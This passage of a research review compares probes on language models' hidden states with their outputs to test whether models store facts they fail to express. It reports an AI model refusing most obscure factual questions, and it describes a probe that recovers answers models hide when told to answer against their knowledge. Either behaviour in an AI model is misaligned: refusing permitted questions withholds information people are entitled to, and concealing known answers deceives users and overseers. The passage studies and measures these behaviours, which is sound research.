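A probe could therefore get more than two thirds of the way from chance to its full score without the information needed to check the conclusion. Its score without that information depended on how the researchers made the conclusion false. When they added a negation, the probe reached an AUC of 0.933 from the candidate alone. It reached only 0.592 when they swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, so that the true and false versions contained the same words. With the right premises, the probe reached 0.915 on these swaps, which is good evidence that it detected more than surface features of the sentence.

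Two baselines that used only the text, without the model's hidden states, scored lower than the probe. Word overlap between the candidate and the premises reached an AUC of 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder reached 0.642. The hidden states of Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, gave an AUC of 0.990 on the same trials, so the probe's advantage over these baselines doesn't mean that the information was specific to Qwen.

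Kirin tested visible features on a task more like choosing among candidates. For each logic puzzle, the model wrote four answers and a probe on its hidden states picked one. On 39 test questions where some of the four answers were right and some wrong, the probe picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random picks. A selector that used only visible features, such as answer length and whether the answer had a final-answer line, was correct 35 times.

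Most of these choices were easy. In 34 of the 39 cases, at least one reply gave no answer in a recognisable format, and in 26 cases avoiding such replies was enough to guarantee a correct choice. Kirin then resampled until all four replies had a readable answer. The probe was now correct on 27 of 32 questions and the visible features on 24, while chance would give about 21. The probe may have a real advantage here, but 32 questions are too few to be sure.

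Replies of the wrong type could have a similar effect on the entity questions, because the grading procedure keeps them in the list as wrong answers. The judge's written steps already record whether a reply names a person or a company, so it would be easy to drop these replies and recalculate K for every scorer. If the probe's lead depends on detecting such replies better than P(True) does, the lead should shrink once they are dropped.

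The look of the answers may not explain the probe's whole lead. P(True) can use many of the same clues, since its prompt includes both the question and the candidate answer. The probe also had the higher average K in all 12 combinations of model and relation. A single clue is unlikely to account for all 12 results, because a shared surname can help with spouses but not with record labels, and a word like "Volvo" in the question can help with manufacturers but rarely with authors. But the probe was trained on labelled examples from all four relations, so it could have learned a different clue for each.

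### Missing controls

The study by Gekhman and colleagues has no control that measures how well a scorer would do from the wording or from another model's hidden states. Four tests on the existing candidate lists would help:

| Control | What the scorer can use | What a high K would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Score each candidate without a question | The candidate alone | Correct answers look different or are better known |
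| Pair each candidate with another question about the same relation | The candidate and the relation | Correct answers suit the relation in general |
| Train a word-counting classifier on the same labelled pairs | The wording of the question and candidate | Clues such as shared words are sufficient |
| Train a probe on another model's hidden states | The wording and whatever the other model knows | The fact is widely known, or the wording gives it away |

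For the first two controls, it would be best to train a new probe on each altered prompt as well as apply the original one. The original probe could fail only because the hidden states without the right question differ from those it was trained on, which would make the clues seem weaker than they are.

A text-only control also needs a classifier that doesn't store facts, such as one that only counts words. Large text encoders can store facts, as early tests of BERT showed, so a good result from one might reflect knowledge rather than wording. In Kirin's comparison of right and wrong answers to the same question, a word-counting classifier picked the right answer in 75% of the 73 pairs, about the same as the probe's 74%. The probe did distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but similar accuracy was possible without reading hidden states.

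Results from another model's hidden states would be harder to interpret. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers to find where a false passage begins in generated text. They report that a second model's hidden states could match or beat those of the model that wrote the text, even when the second model was smaller. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes on an observing model's hidden states detected answers that the supplied documents didn't support, with AUCs of 0.879 to 0.894. But an observer can check those answers against the documents, and closed-book questions don't come with any.

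If Llama's hidden states ranked Gemma's candidates as well as Gemma's own did, the two models might know the same facts, or the wording might reveal the answers. Comparing the models on questions that only one of them can answer, as *Masked by Consensus* does, would partly separate these explanations. If Llama's hidden states still ranked the candidates well on questions where its output scores did badly, the reason could be clues in the wording or Llama's hidden knowledge. The word-counting control would help to decide between the two.

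### A readable signal that the model may not use

Even if all these controls favoured the probe and the hidden states did contain information about the fact, the model might not use it. Villuri and colleagues cite two earlier works on this problem. In *Probing Classifiers* (2022), Belinkov warns that a model need not use the information a probe can decode. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang call for controls that separate what the representations contain from what the probe can learn by itself.

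One such control is to train a probe on shuffled labels, which leave it nothing real to learn. In a separate task, ranking finished answers, Kirin's shuffled-label probes picked a best answer 33% to 42% of the time, although chance was 28%, and Kirin could not find out why. Comparing a probe only with theoretical chance can therefore make it look better than it is. K is partly protected because its test uses facts that weren't in the training data, but a shuffled-label probe would still be a useful check on the value of 0.5 expected from random scores.

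A model's hidden state can carry information that doesn't affect its output, because the output depends on only some directions in that state. In the last layer, the logit margin between two answer tokens is u · h plus a constant, where h is the hidden state and u is the difference between the weights for the two tokens. Changing h at right angles to u doesn't affect the margin, but a probe with different weights can still detect the change. Villuri and colleagues found that in Qwen3-0.6B, true and false conclusions were 75% as far apart along the output direction as along the probe's direction. In the 4B model, the two distances were equal.

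The entity-question probe reads a hidden state that the model computes after the candidate is already in the text. When Gemma generates its own answer to the Volvo question, it has to choose the first token before "Volvo Buses" appears in the text. The link between the company and the bus might become detectable only once both names are present, which would be too late to guide the answer. The probe's correct ranking would then be consistent with the model's failure to produce "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. This explanation doesn't work for P(True), because the checking prompt also contains the candidate.

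Showing that a model uses a signal requires changing the signal and observing the effect. Kirin tried to improve the looped model's answers by adding directions to its hidden states. The directions were chosen in seven ways, and some came directly from probes. The outputs changed, but success on new questions did not consistently improve. These were small tests on one model, using directions from older probes. However, Gekhman and colleagues cite other work in which such steering made models answer correctly where they had previously failed.

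For the ranking of candidates, adding a fixed direction would be a poor test. In the last layer, adding the same vector v to every hidden state changes every margin by the same amount, u · v, which cancels when K compares two candidates. Removing the probe's direction, given by its weights w, from the hidden states would be more informative:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

Removing the probe's direction changes each candidate's hidden state by a different amount, depending on the probe's score for it. The test would use a probe trained on the checking prompt, so that the direction comes from the same hidden states that produce P(True). If K for P(True) then fell further than it did after removing a random direction, the model must have been using some of what the probe detects. If K stayed the same, the probe would probably be detecting information that the model doesn't use in its verdict.

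## Hidden-state measurements in other models and question sets

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on four kinds of fact. Other researchers have compared hidden states with outputs on trivia, rare entities, mythology and exam questions, in models of up to 34 billion parameters. Most report that hidden states do better. But the largest gaps come from comparing different tasks or different metrics, and they are much smaller when hidden states and outputs are tested in the same way.

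### Choosing among sampled trivia answers

Before *Inside-Out*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They let the models answer TriviaQA questions freely and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. The paper shares five authors with *Inside-Out* and was presented at ICLR in 2025.

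Their main finding was that a probe predicts correctness better when it reads the hidden state at the exact answer than at the end of the reply. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", because changing that word would change whether the reply is correct. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe on the last token of the exact answer had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe on the last token of the whole reply. A probe at the end of the question had an AUC of 0.76. Roughly three quarters of the best probe's advantage over chance was therefore available before the model had written anything, presumably because the hidden state reflected how hard the question was.

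The external scores were P(True) and various summaries of the token probabilities, such as the lowest probability of any token in the exact answer. In a second test, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and took the one that the probe scored highest. They compared this choice with the greedy answer and with a majority vote, which takes the most frequent of the 30. All three are shares of questions answered correctly, so they are on the same scale. The results on TriviaQA were:

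| Model | AUC, best output score | AUC, probe | Greedy answer (% right) | Majority vote (% right) | Probe's choice (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 63 | 65 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.85 | 63 | 67 | 71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 66 | 68 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 69 | 71 | 73 |

The probe beats the output scores only in the instruction-tuned models. Its AUC is nearly the same for all four models, while the output scores are worse in the tuned versions. Perhaps tuning made the token probabilities less informative and left the hidden states mostly unchanged. But the researchers prompted the base and tuned models differently, which may account for some of the difference. Scoring the candidate lists of Gekhman and colleagues with both versions of a model would show whether tuning also affects the gap in K.

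The averages combine kinds of question with very different results. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked the correct answer, Blaenavon. On questions like this, where one wrong answer made up at least half the samples but the right one appeared at least once, the probe was correct 53% of the time. A majority vote scores 0% on these questions by definition, so a fairer comparison is a random pick, which was correct 15% of the time. For the base version of Mistral, the difference was much smaller, at 27% against 20%. On questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct usually got right, the probe was less accurate than a majority vote, at 89% against 99%.

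In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) ran a similar test on TriviaQA with one model, using only questions for which the model had produced both a right and a wrong answer. Choosing an answer by hidden states was correct 71% of the time, compared with 56% for self-consistency, which uses agreement among the samples, and 42% for chance. Choosing by the text of the candidates alone was correct 54% of the time, almost as often as self-consistency.

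### Carrying a probe over to other questions

If hidden states encoded truth in one general way, a probe trained on trivia should also work on other tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most of the AUCs they reported were above 0.5, but they had subtracted any AUC below 0.5 from 1, so 0.3 became 0.7. They did this to catch signals that reverse between datasets, but it also meant that no result could fall below 0.5, even by chance.

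Probes transferred to another dataset rarely did better than the lowest raw score among the exact answer's tokens, an output measure that needs no training. The exceptions were between datasets that call for similar skills. Probes carried over among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set about film roles), and among three sets that test common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truthfulness in several "skill-specific" ways.

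This suggests that testing a probe on entity relations it wasn't trained on could help rule out surface clues. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four relations. A probe trained only on spouses and authors could not have learned what correct manufacturer names tend to look like. If it still ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", stored knowledge would be a more likely explanation.

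### Facts about entities named once in the training data

Ye and colleagues selected entities whose names appear exactly once in OLMo 2's training corpus. They had another language model write four-option questions about these rare entities and about common ones, then tested the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. In their summary, they report that the models encode rare facts with "high separability (84%)" but express them only 54% of the time.

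Both figures come from the table that compares common and rare entities, and are for the 7B model with no worked examples in the prompt. The 54% is the model's accuracy (53.64%) over 11 answers to each question, one greedy and ten sampled. Guessing would give 25%. The 84% is the average score that a linear probe gave to the correct answers (0.8429 on a scale from 0 to 1).

An average score for correct answers doesn't measure separability, because it leaves out the wrong answers. A probe that gave 0.84 to every option would get the same 84% without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On the Volvo question, by contrast, the probe ranked both correct names above every wrong one, but its average score for them was only 0.27.

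The average probe score is a poor measure of knowledge, as another comparison in the same table shows. The 32B model answered 92% of questions about common entities correctly and 68% of those about rare ones, but its average probe score was lower for common entities (72%) than for rare ones (84%). If the score measured knowledge, the model would know more about the rare entities than the common ones.

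Ye and colleagues warn that the absolute values of their measures can't be compared, and rely on ranks instead. Among the combinations of model size, entity group and prompt, the 7B model on rare entities without examples ranked 9th for probe score and 23rd for accuracy. But the probe scores are so close together that a small difference in score can change the rank by many places. The 13B model scored 82.2 on rare entities, only two points below the 7B model, and ranked 19th.

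The table also contains a fairer comparison, for which Ye and colleagues adapted Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to score all four options and counted the highest-scoring one as its answer. For the 7B model on rare entities, the classifier was right 75.7% of the time, 22 points above the model's own accuracy on the same questions, with the same chance level.

Even this gap may not reflect stored facts. The researchers also ran the classifier on their questions about events after OLMo 2's release. On the questions drawn from Wikipedia articles about current events, the 7B model chose the right option 33% of the time and the classifier 53%. For the 32B model, the figures were 44% and 60%. Since the models couldn't have learned these facts, the classifier's lead must have another source, such as the wording of the options or how plausible they are. On RealTime QA, an existing set of news questions,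 the classifier had little or no lead at any model size. The lead on the Wikipedia questions therefore seems to depend on how they were written, and the rare-entity questions could have the same problem.

The gap also appeared for only some kinds of learned fact. On questions from academic papers, the classifier and the models' answers were within about three points of each other at all three model sizes.

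Ye and colleagues count length-normalised generation probability as an internal measure, while Gekhman and colleagues count it as external.

### Recognising a culture and naming its gods

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, report much larger gaps. They took 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, from a standard index of folklore motifs and found the figure that fills each role in each of ten cultures, giving 270 names. They tested 18 open models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters.

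For the internal measure, the model read a sentence that gave a name and its role but not the culture. A linear probe on the hidden states of the name then predicted which of the ten cultures it came from. For the external measure, the prompt gave the culture and the role, and the model had to produce the name. On average, the best layer's probe was right for 79% of names, and the models' answers were right for 26%. Chelombitko and colleagues describe most of the difference as knowledge that the models represent but fail to express.

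The probe is given a name and picks its culture from ten options, while the model is given the culture and has to produce the name. The name itself also gives strong hints, as a classifier that used only short sequences of letters was right 60% of the time. Recognising that a name is Japanese is much easier than recalling which Japanese deity fills a particular role, so a model could pass the probe test without having stored the fact needed to answer the question.

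The wrong answers also suggest that the models didn't know the names. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, so it was apparently guessing. Gemma, by contrast, strongly preferred one wrong answer on the Volvo question.

Chelombitko and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and ran a multiple-choice version. The model had to pick, for example, the Finnish sky god from the ten sky gods, so chance accuracy was 10%, as in the probe's task. Average accuracy rose to 67%, and the gap to the probe fell from 53 points to 12. In seven of the 18 models, multiple-choice accuracy matched or beat the probe's. They conclude that the remaining loss happens when the model has to generate a name. That may be right, but multiple choice is also an external scorer, so the models' success at it is evidence against hidden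 knowledge.

Asking in the culture's own language as well as in English, and accepting a correct answer in either, also recovered some of the missing names, raising the share recovered by 8 percentage points. Additional English wordings did not explain the gain. This fits the suggestion by Calderon and colleagues that whether a model expresses a fact may depend on context.

To get causal evidence, Chelombitko and colleagues replaced the hidden states for a prompt about one culture with those for a prompt about another. The swap was most likely to change the model's preferred name in the last quarter of the layers. They infer that the models turn cultural information into a name late. However, a hidden state near the end already contains most of the results of the other prompt's computation, so swapping it in would probably change the answer whichever layer the model had found the name in.

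### The effect of model size

In all five families with more than one size, Chelombitko and colleagues found a smaller gap in the largest model than in the smallest. For Llama, the gap fell from 0.70 at 1.2 billion parameters to 0.63 at 8 billion, as the probe's accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.88 and the model's own from 0.09 to 0.25. They stress that no family closes the gap. Subtracting multiple-choice accuracy from the probe's accuracy gives a very different picture:

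| Family | Smallest and largest model | Probe minus free answers | Probe minus multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1.2B → 8B | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.14 |
| Phi 4 | 3.8B → 14B | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.31 → 0.00 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6B → 34B | 0.64 → 0.57 | 0.35 → 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B → 7B | 0.63 → 0.57 | 0.35 → 0.13 |
| Gemma 4 | 2B → 31B | 0.34 → 0.33 | 0.20 → −0.26 |

With free answers, the gap falls by at most 0.08. With multiple choice, it disappears or reverses in three families and becomes much smaller in the other two. Two entries are doubtful. The smallest Llama rarely responded with a letter, which inflates its multiple-choice gap. The study gives the largest Gemma's free-answer gap as 0.33 in one place and 0.26 in another.

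The gap for rare facts in OLMo 2 also shrinks with size, but mainly when the prompt contains no worked examples. The classifier reads only the question and an option, so its accuracy is the same with either prompt:

| OLMo 2 | Classifier (% right) | Answers, no examples (% right) | Answers, five examples (% right) | Gap, no examples | Gap, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 75.7 | 53.6 | 63.3 | 22.1 | 12.4 |
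| 13B | 77.4 | 60.9 | 64.3 | 13.1 + 3.4 = 16.5 | 13.1 |
| 32B | 79.4 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |

With five examples, the gap is about 12 points at every size. The examples remove 3.4 of the 16.5 points at 13B and almost 10 of the 22 at 7B, so much of the apparent effect of size comes from the smallest model's difficulty with an unfamiliar format. Random sampling also lowers that model's accuracy but doesn't affect the classifier's choice. On rare entities, the model's most frequent answer made up only 74% of its 11 attempts.

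The models' ability to check their own answers improved much more with size. On questions from academic papers, the 7B model's verdicts were right 28% of the time and the 32B model's 84%. But a model that called every answer incorrect would have been right about 24% of the time, so the 7B model probably rejected nearly everything. Villuri and colleagues found a similar misplaced cutoff, but in the opposite direction. Since a constant offset doesn't affect K, the improvement doesn't show that larger models would rank candidates better by P(True).

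Hidden states still contain information specific to one model at 32 billion parameters. *Masked by Consensus* used probes to predict whether Qwen3-32B would answer correctly. The model's own hidden states had no reliable advantage over other models' states on the full test sets, but they had a significant advantage on the TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions where the models disagreed, as with the smaller models. None of these studies measured K at several sizes within a family, so it is still unknown how the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found changes with model size.

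### Answers withheld on instruction

A model can also give a wrong answer because a prompt tells it to. Dingeto studied this with a method called Probe of Internal Recognition, which borrows from a forensic test that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and looks for a stronger response to it. The method starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when nothing tells it to hide the answer. For each option, it records the hidden state x at the option's last token, and then computes a direction w:

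w = average over known questions of (x for the correct option − mean x for the wrong options)

On new questions, the method treats the option with the highest value of w · x as the one the model recognises. Dingeto then told the models to answer contrary to their knowledge. Across eight models from five families (Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi), the method identified the concealed answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance is 0.25.

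The experiment shows that an instruction to conceal an answer can change the model's output while the answer stays readable in the hidden states. This is not hidden knowledge in Gekhman and colleagues' sense, because the model's ordinary output already reveals the fact. The known questions are defined as those the model answers correctly when it isn't concealing anything.

The method scored only 0.28 to 0.40 on the questions that the models didn't know, which include ordinary failures. This is partly a selection effect. These questions were grouped together because the model preferred a wrong option, so a method that detects the model's preference will usually pick a wrong option too. Still, if the hidden states had clearly marked the right answer to most of these questions in the same way, the score would have been much higher.

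The method needs few labels. With Gemma 2 9B, ten known questions were enough to identify the concealed answer 82% of the time, and using 160 made no real difference. A direction computed on one set of exam questions also worked on others, with a loss of at most 0.05. This transfer is better than Orgad and colleagues found, but all of these sets have the same multiple-choice format. Rescaling the activations mattered more. Accuracy for one Gemma 3 model rose from 0.389 to 0.735 after Dingeto rescaled them so that a few very large ones no longer dominated. A weak probe result can therefore result from how a researcher processes the hidden states.

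Dingeto also tested whether the model uses this direction. Adding it to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The entity-question probe lacks this kind of causal evidence. However, the effect is modest, and a further test did not establish that the direction is necessary for the model to answer.

### The results side by side

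A brief search found no study that applies the method of Gekhman and colleagues to newer or larger models, or to TriviaQA. *LLM Microscope* (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden states of six models answering questions from TriviaQA and MMLU, but it predicted whether answers were correct and did not rank many candidate answers to the same question.

The studies that compare hidden states with outputs measure such different things that averaging their gaps would be meaningless:

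| Study | Models | Questions | Internal measure | External measure | Internal against external | Same scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | 3 models, 7B to 9B | Four relations from EntityQuestions | K of a probe | K of the best output score | 40% higher on average | Yes |
| Orgad and colleagues | 4 models, 7B and 8B | TriviaQA | Accuracy of the probe's choice among 30 samples | Accuracy of a majority vote | 62–73% against 65–71% | Yes |
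| Ye and colleagues, headline figures | OLMo 2, 7B | Four-option questions on rare entities | Average probe score for correct answers | Accuracy of the model's choices | 84% against 54% | No |
| Ye and colleagues, classifier | OLMo 2, 7B to 32B | Four-option questions on rare entities | Accuracy of the classifier's choice | Accuracy of the model's choices, no examples | 76–79% against 54–68% | Yes, but only the model's choices involve sampling |
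| Chelombitko and colleagues, free answers | 18 models, 1.2B to 34B | 270 mythological names | Finding the culture from the name | Producing the name from the culture | 79% against 26% on average | No |
| Chelombitko and colleagues, multiple choice | 18 models, 1.2B to 34B | The same names | Finding the culture from the name | Picking the name from ten | 79% against 67% on average | Same chance level, different tasks |
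| Dingeto, concealed answers | 8 models from five families | Multiple-choice questions the model can answer | Accuracy of the option with the highest score | Answers given under an instruction to conceal | 70–87% against answers that are wrong by selection | No |
| Dingeto, free answers | 1 model | TriviaQA, with right and wrong samples | Accuracy of the choice by hidden states | Accuracy of self-consistency | 71% against 56% | Yes |

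## Larger models and reasoning before the answer

The three models in *Inside-Out* have seven to nine billion parameters, and the largest model in any of the other probe comparisons has 34 billion. The strongest commercial models are closed, so outsiders can send prompts and read replies but can't see hidden states. Most closed models don't reveal token probabilities either, as Calderon and colleagues note, so outsiders can't compute the usual external scores or the internal ones.

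The obstacle for large open models is the amount of computation required. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, and anyone with enough hardware could record their hidden states. But *Inside-Out* drew 1,000 samples for each of about 1,700 test questions, or about 1.7 million answers per model, before any grading or scoring. Calderon and colleagues generated about 4.5 million answers across 13 models in total.

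Their study covers much larger models because it uses only written answers. It therefore measures something else, the difference between what a model writes when prompted with the text around a fact and when prompted with only a question.

### Deciding from answers alone that a model has stored a fact

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is the name of the founding bassist of the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, they give it the text of the band's article up to the words "along with bassist" and ask it to continue. A second test replaces the unfinished sentence with a direct question. The model answers each test eight times, and it counts as having encoded the fact if most of its answers to either test are right.

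The four questions that test knowledge leave out the article text. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band. The researchers ask them with and without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They always test encoding without thinking, so a model can't pass by working out the answer.

The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts:

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way |
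|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Five of the 13 models encoded more than 95% of the facts, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not storage, now limits the strongest models they tested. They also argue that scaling improves encoding more than recall. Their evidence is that the share of facts Gemma 3 encoded but failed to recall without thinking rose from 13.5% at one billion parameters to 40.2% at 27 billion. But the larger model had encoded many more facts, and as a share of the facts each model encoded, these failures fell from 94% to 53%. This decline is closer to the narrowing gaps that Ye and colleagues and Villuri and colleagues found with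 probes.

The rules also widen the difference between encoding and knowing. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact, but all four to know it. If a model passed each test 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%. Real tests of the same fact aren't independent, but GPT-5's results still show the effect. It passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and all four questions for only about 65%. EntityQuestions asks in only one direction, so the 17% shortfall on direct questions is the more relevant figure.

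Failures were more common for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 passed both of them for 74% of encoded facts.

The wording of the question mattered less. In 104 comparisons between questions close to the Wikipedia text and more natural versions, the researchers found no significant difference in success rates. This slightly eases the concern that *Inside-Out* uses only one wording per question, although a model can have the same average success rate on two wordings and still fail on different facts.

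These results do not establish hidden knowledge, because a model that correctly completes the sentence about the bassist has expressed the fact in its output. The hidden states could still contain knowledge that the model does not express.

### How much thinking recovers

Among encoded facts that a model doesn't know without thinking, the share that thinking recovers is:

share recovered = known only with thinking / (known only with thinking + not known either way)

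For Gemini 3 Pro this is 14.9/(14.9 + 10.9), or 58%. Across the seven models trained to think before answering, the share ranges from 42% to 64%, in line with the 40–65% that Calderon and colleagues report. Prompting other models to reason step by step helped less, recovering 34% for the two GPT-4.1 models and between 4% and 21% for the Gemma 3 models. It also made the three larger Gemma models less consistent.

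Calderon and colleagues say in one place that thinking recovered 5–15% of the facts that the models had not encoded, and in another that it recovered 5–20%. Their detailed results imply about 4% to 19%, so the wider range is the better summary. These percentages are based on few facts. Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode only about 40, and thinking recovered roughly six.

The researchers take the contrast between encoded and non-encoded facts as evidence that thinking helps models retrieve stored facts. They acknowledge that the contrast doesn't rule out inference, because a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer the answer. They favour retrieval because each question asks for a single fact and requires no chain of deductions.

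### What the extra tokens contribute

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps with such simple questions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Half of their 2,000 questions came from the four relations in *Inside-Out*, and the rest from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. They drew 100 answers per question and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right.

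Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. The researchers conclude that reasoning lets models reach answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. This conclusion is less secure because they discarded the least probable tokens at each sampling step, which may have excluded some correct answers. For Qwen, they kept tokens covering 95% of the probability with reasoning but only 80% without it, which could account for part of the difference.

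To test whether extra computation alone helps, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Each additional token gives the model another position at which to compute, and later positions can build on the results. The accuracy of a single answer changed as follows:

| | SimpleQA-Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
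| Reasoning off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Full reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The comparison is approximate because the last row leaves out 25 and 39 of the 1,000 questions respectively, but filler seems to provide at least three quarters of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Some of that gain could come from the model working better in its reasoning mode. Inserting the phrase only once, which tests for this, helped less than repeating it. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to a total input of 2,048 tokens and declined steadily from 4,096 onwards. No amount of filler matched full reasoning across the range of k.

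The content of the reasoning therefore also matters. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues had a language model extract the facts mentioned in each reasoning text and remove any that repeated the question or gave its answer. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash as a list, either in place of its reasoning or as context with reasoning off. In both cases, pass@k was considerably higher than with filler of about the same length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the list worked as well as the full reasoning and used far fewer tokens.

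When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model answered Jitari Malla. Given a list of the earlier kings that it had produced while reasoning, it correctly answered Birendra, but given filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. The researchers call this effect factual priming. Their filter kept facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, and those facts might have served as hints. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the lists helped less, but still clearly more than filler.

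Priming can also lead to wrong answers. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of this difference probably reflects the difficulty of the questions. The relationship was much weaker when reasoning texts for the same question were compared. Across questions, the success rate with false facts rose by about 0.86 points for each point of success with only true facts. This slope is weak evidence that false facts do harm, because random variation in success rates estimated from as few as ten reasoning texts can also push it below one.

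Less capable models had larger relative gains from reasoning, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more hidden knowledge. But they didn't examine hidden states, and a low starting point inflates relative gains. For example, a 10-point rise is a relative gain of 50% for a model that starts at 20%, but only 20% for one that starts at 50%.

### Scoring the output after reasoning

The external scores that the probe has to beat include those taken after the model has reasoned. One such score samples m reasoning texts r₁ … rₘ for a question and averages the probability of each candidate after them:

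P_after(a|q) = (1/m) × [P(a|q, r₁) + … + P(a|q, rₘ)]

P(True) could be averaged in the same way. In the earlier invented example, the probe had a K of 0.84 and the best output score had a K of 0.60, a relative gap of 40%. If reasoning raised the output score's K to 0.70, the gap would fall to 20%. A gap measured without reasoning can therefore overstate how much knowledge a model is unable to express.

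A brief search found no study that measures K after reasoning, though it was too limited to rule one out. In the closest work, Ye and colleagues also prompted OLMo 2 to reason step by step. They found that the difference between common and rare entities persisted, but they didn't rank long lists of candidates.

Such a study would have to prevent the reasoning from settling the ranking too early, because a reasoning text usually ends by choosing an answer, after which all the other candidates may have probabilities close to zero. Removing statements that give the answer, as in *Thinking to Recall*, would keep the related facts and leave the choice open. Using the same reasoning texts for every candidate would also take far less compute than generating new ones for each of 200 or more candidates.

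Comparing a probe of the hidden states before reasoning with an output score after reasoning would show whether reasoning lets the model express what the probe had detected. Taking both measurements after reasoning would show whether the hidden states still contain more knowledge than the output. In either comparison, a higher output score could partly come from inference, such as guessing a spouse from a shared surname, so closing the gap between the probe and output scores would not prove that the model had stored the fact.

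The correction might be small for the models in *Inside-Out*, because they were not trained to reason before answering and step-by-step prompting recovered few facts for the Gemma 3 models. Reasoning is more likely to reduce the gap in models trained to use it, but nobody has published K for those models.

### Refusals

A model can also score badly because it declines to answer. Li tested 201 models on factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, giving a refusal the same score as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%, so Sonnet 4 could not have scored above 15% there, whatever facts it had stored. Li considers it plausible that Sonnet 4 retained the facts but says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers don't prove it.

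Refusals can also hide the effect of reasoning. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, Li found an average gain of only 2.3 points, with changes ranging from a loss of 11.0 to a gain of 17.3. The largest loss was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Li attributes most of the losses to more frequent refusals. Calderon and colleagues leave refusals out of their grades, which may be one reason they found larger gains from thinking. Under their rule, a model that gives three right answers, one wrong answer and four refusals gets a grade of 3/4, but it would get 3/8 if refusals counted as wrong.

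K should be less sensitive to refusals than accuracy. If a model shifts 85% of its probability to "I don't know" and lowers the probability of every name by the same factor, it will rarely answer, but the names keep their order. If the refusal were added to a list of 200 wrong names as another wrong answer, ranking it above the right answer would lower K by at most half a percentage point. Anthropic could therefore compare K for the two Claude models to find out whether Sonnet 4 still ranks the right answers above the wrong ones.
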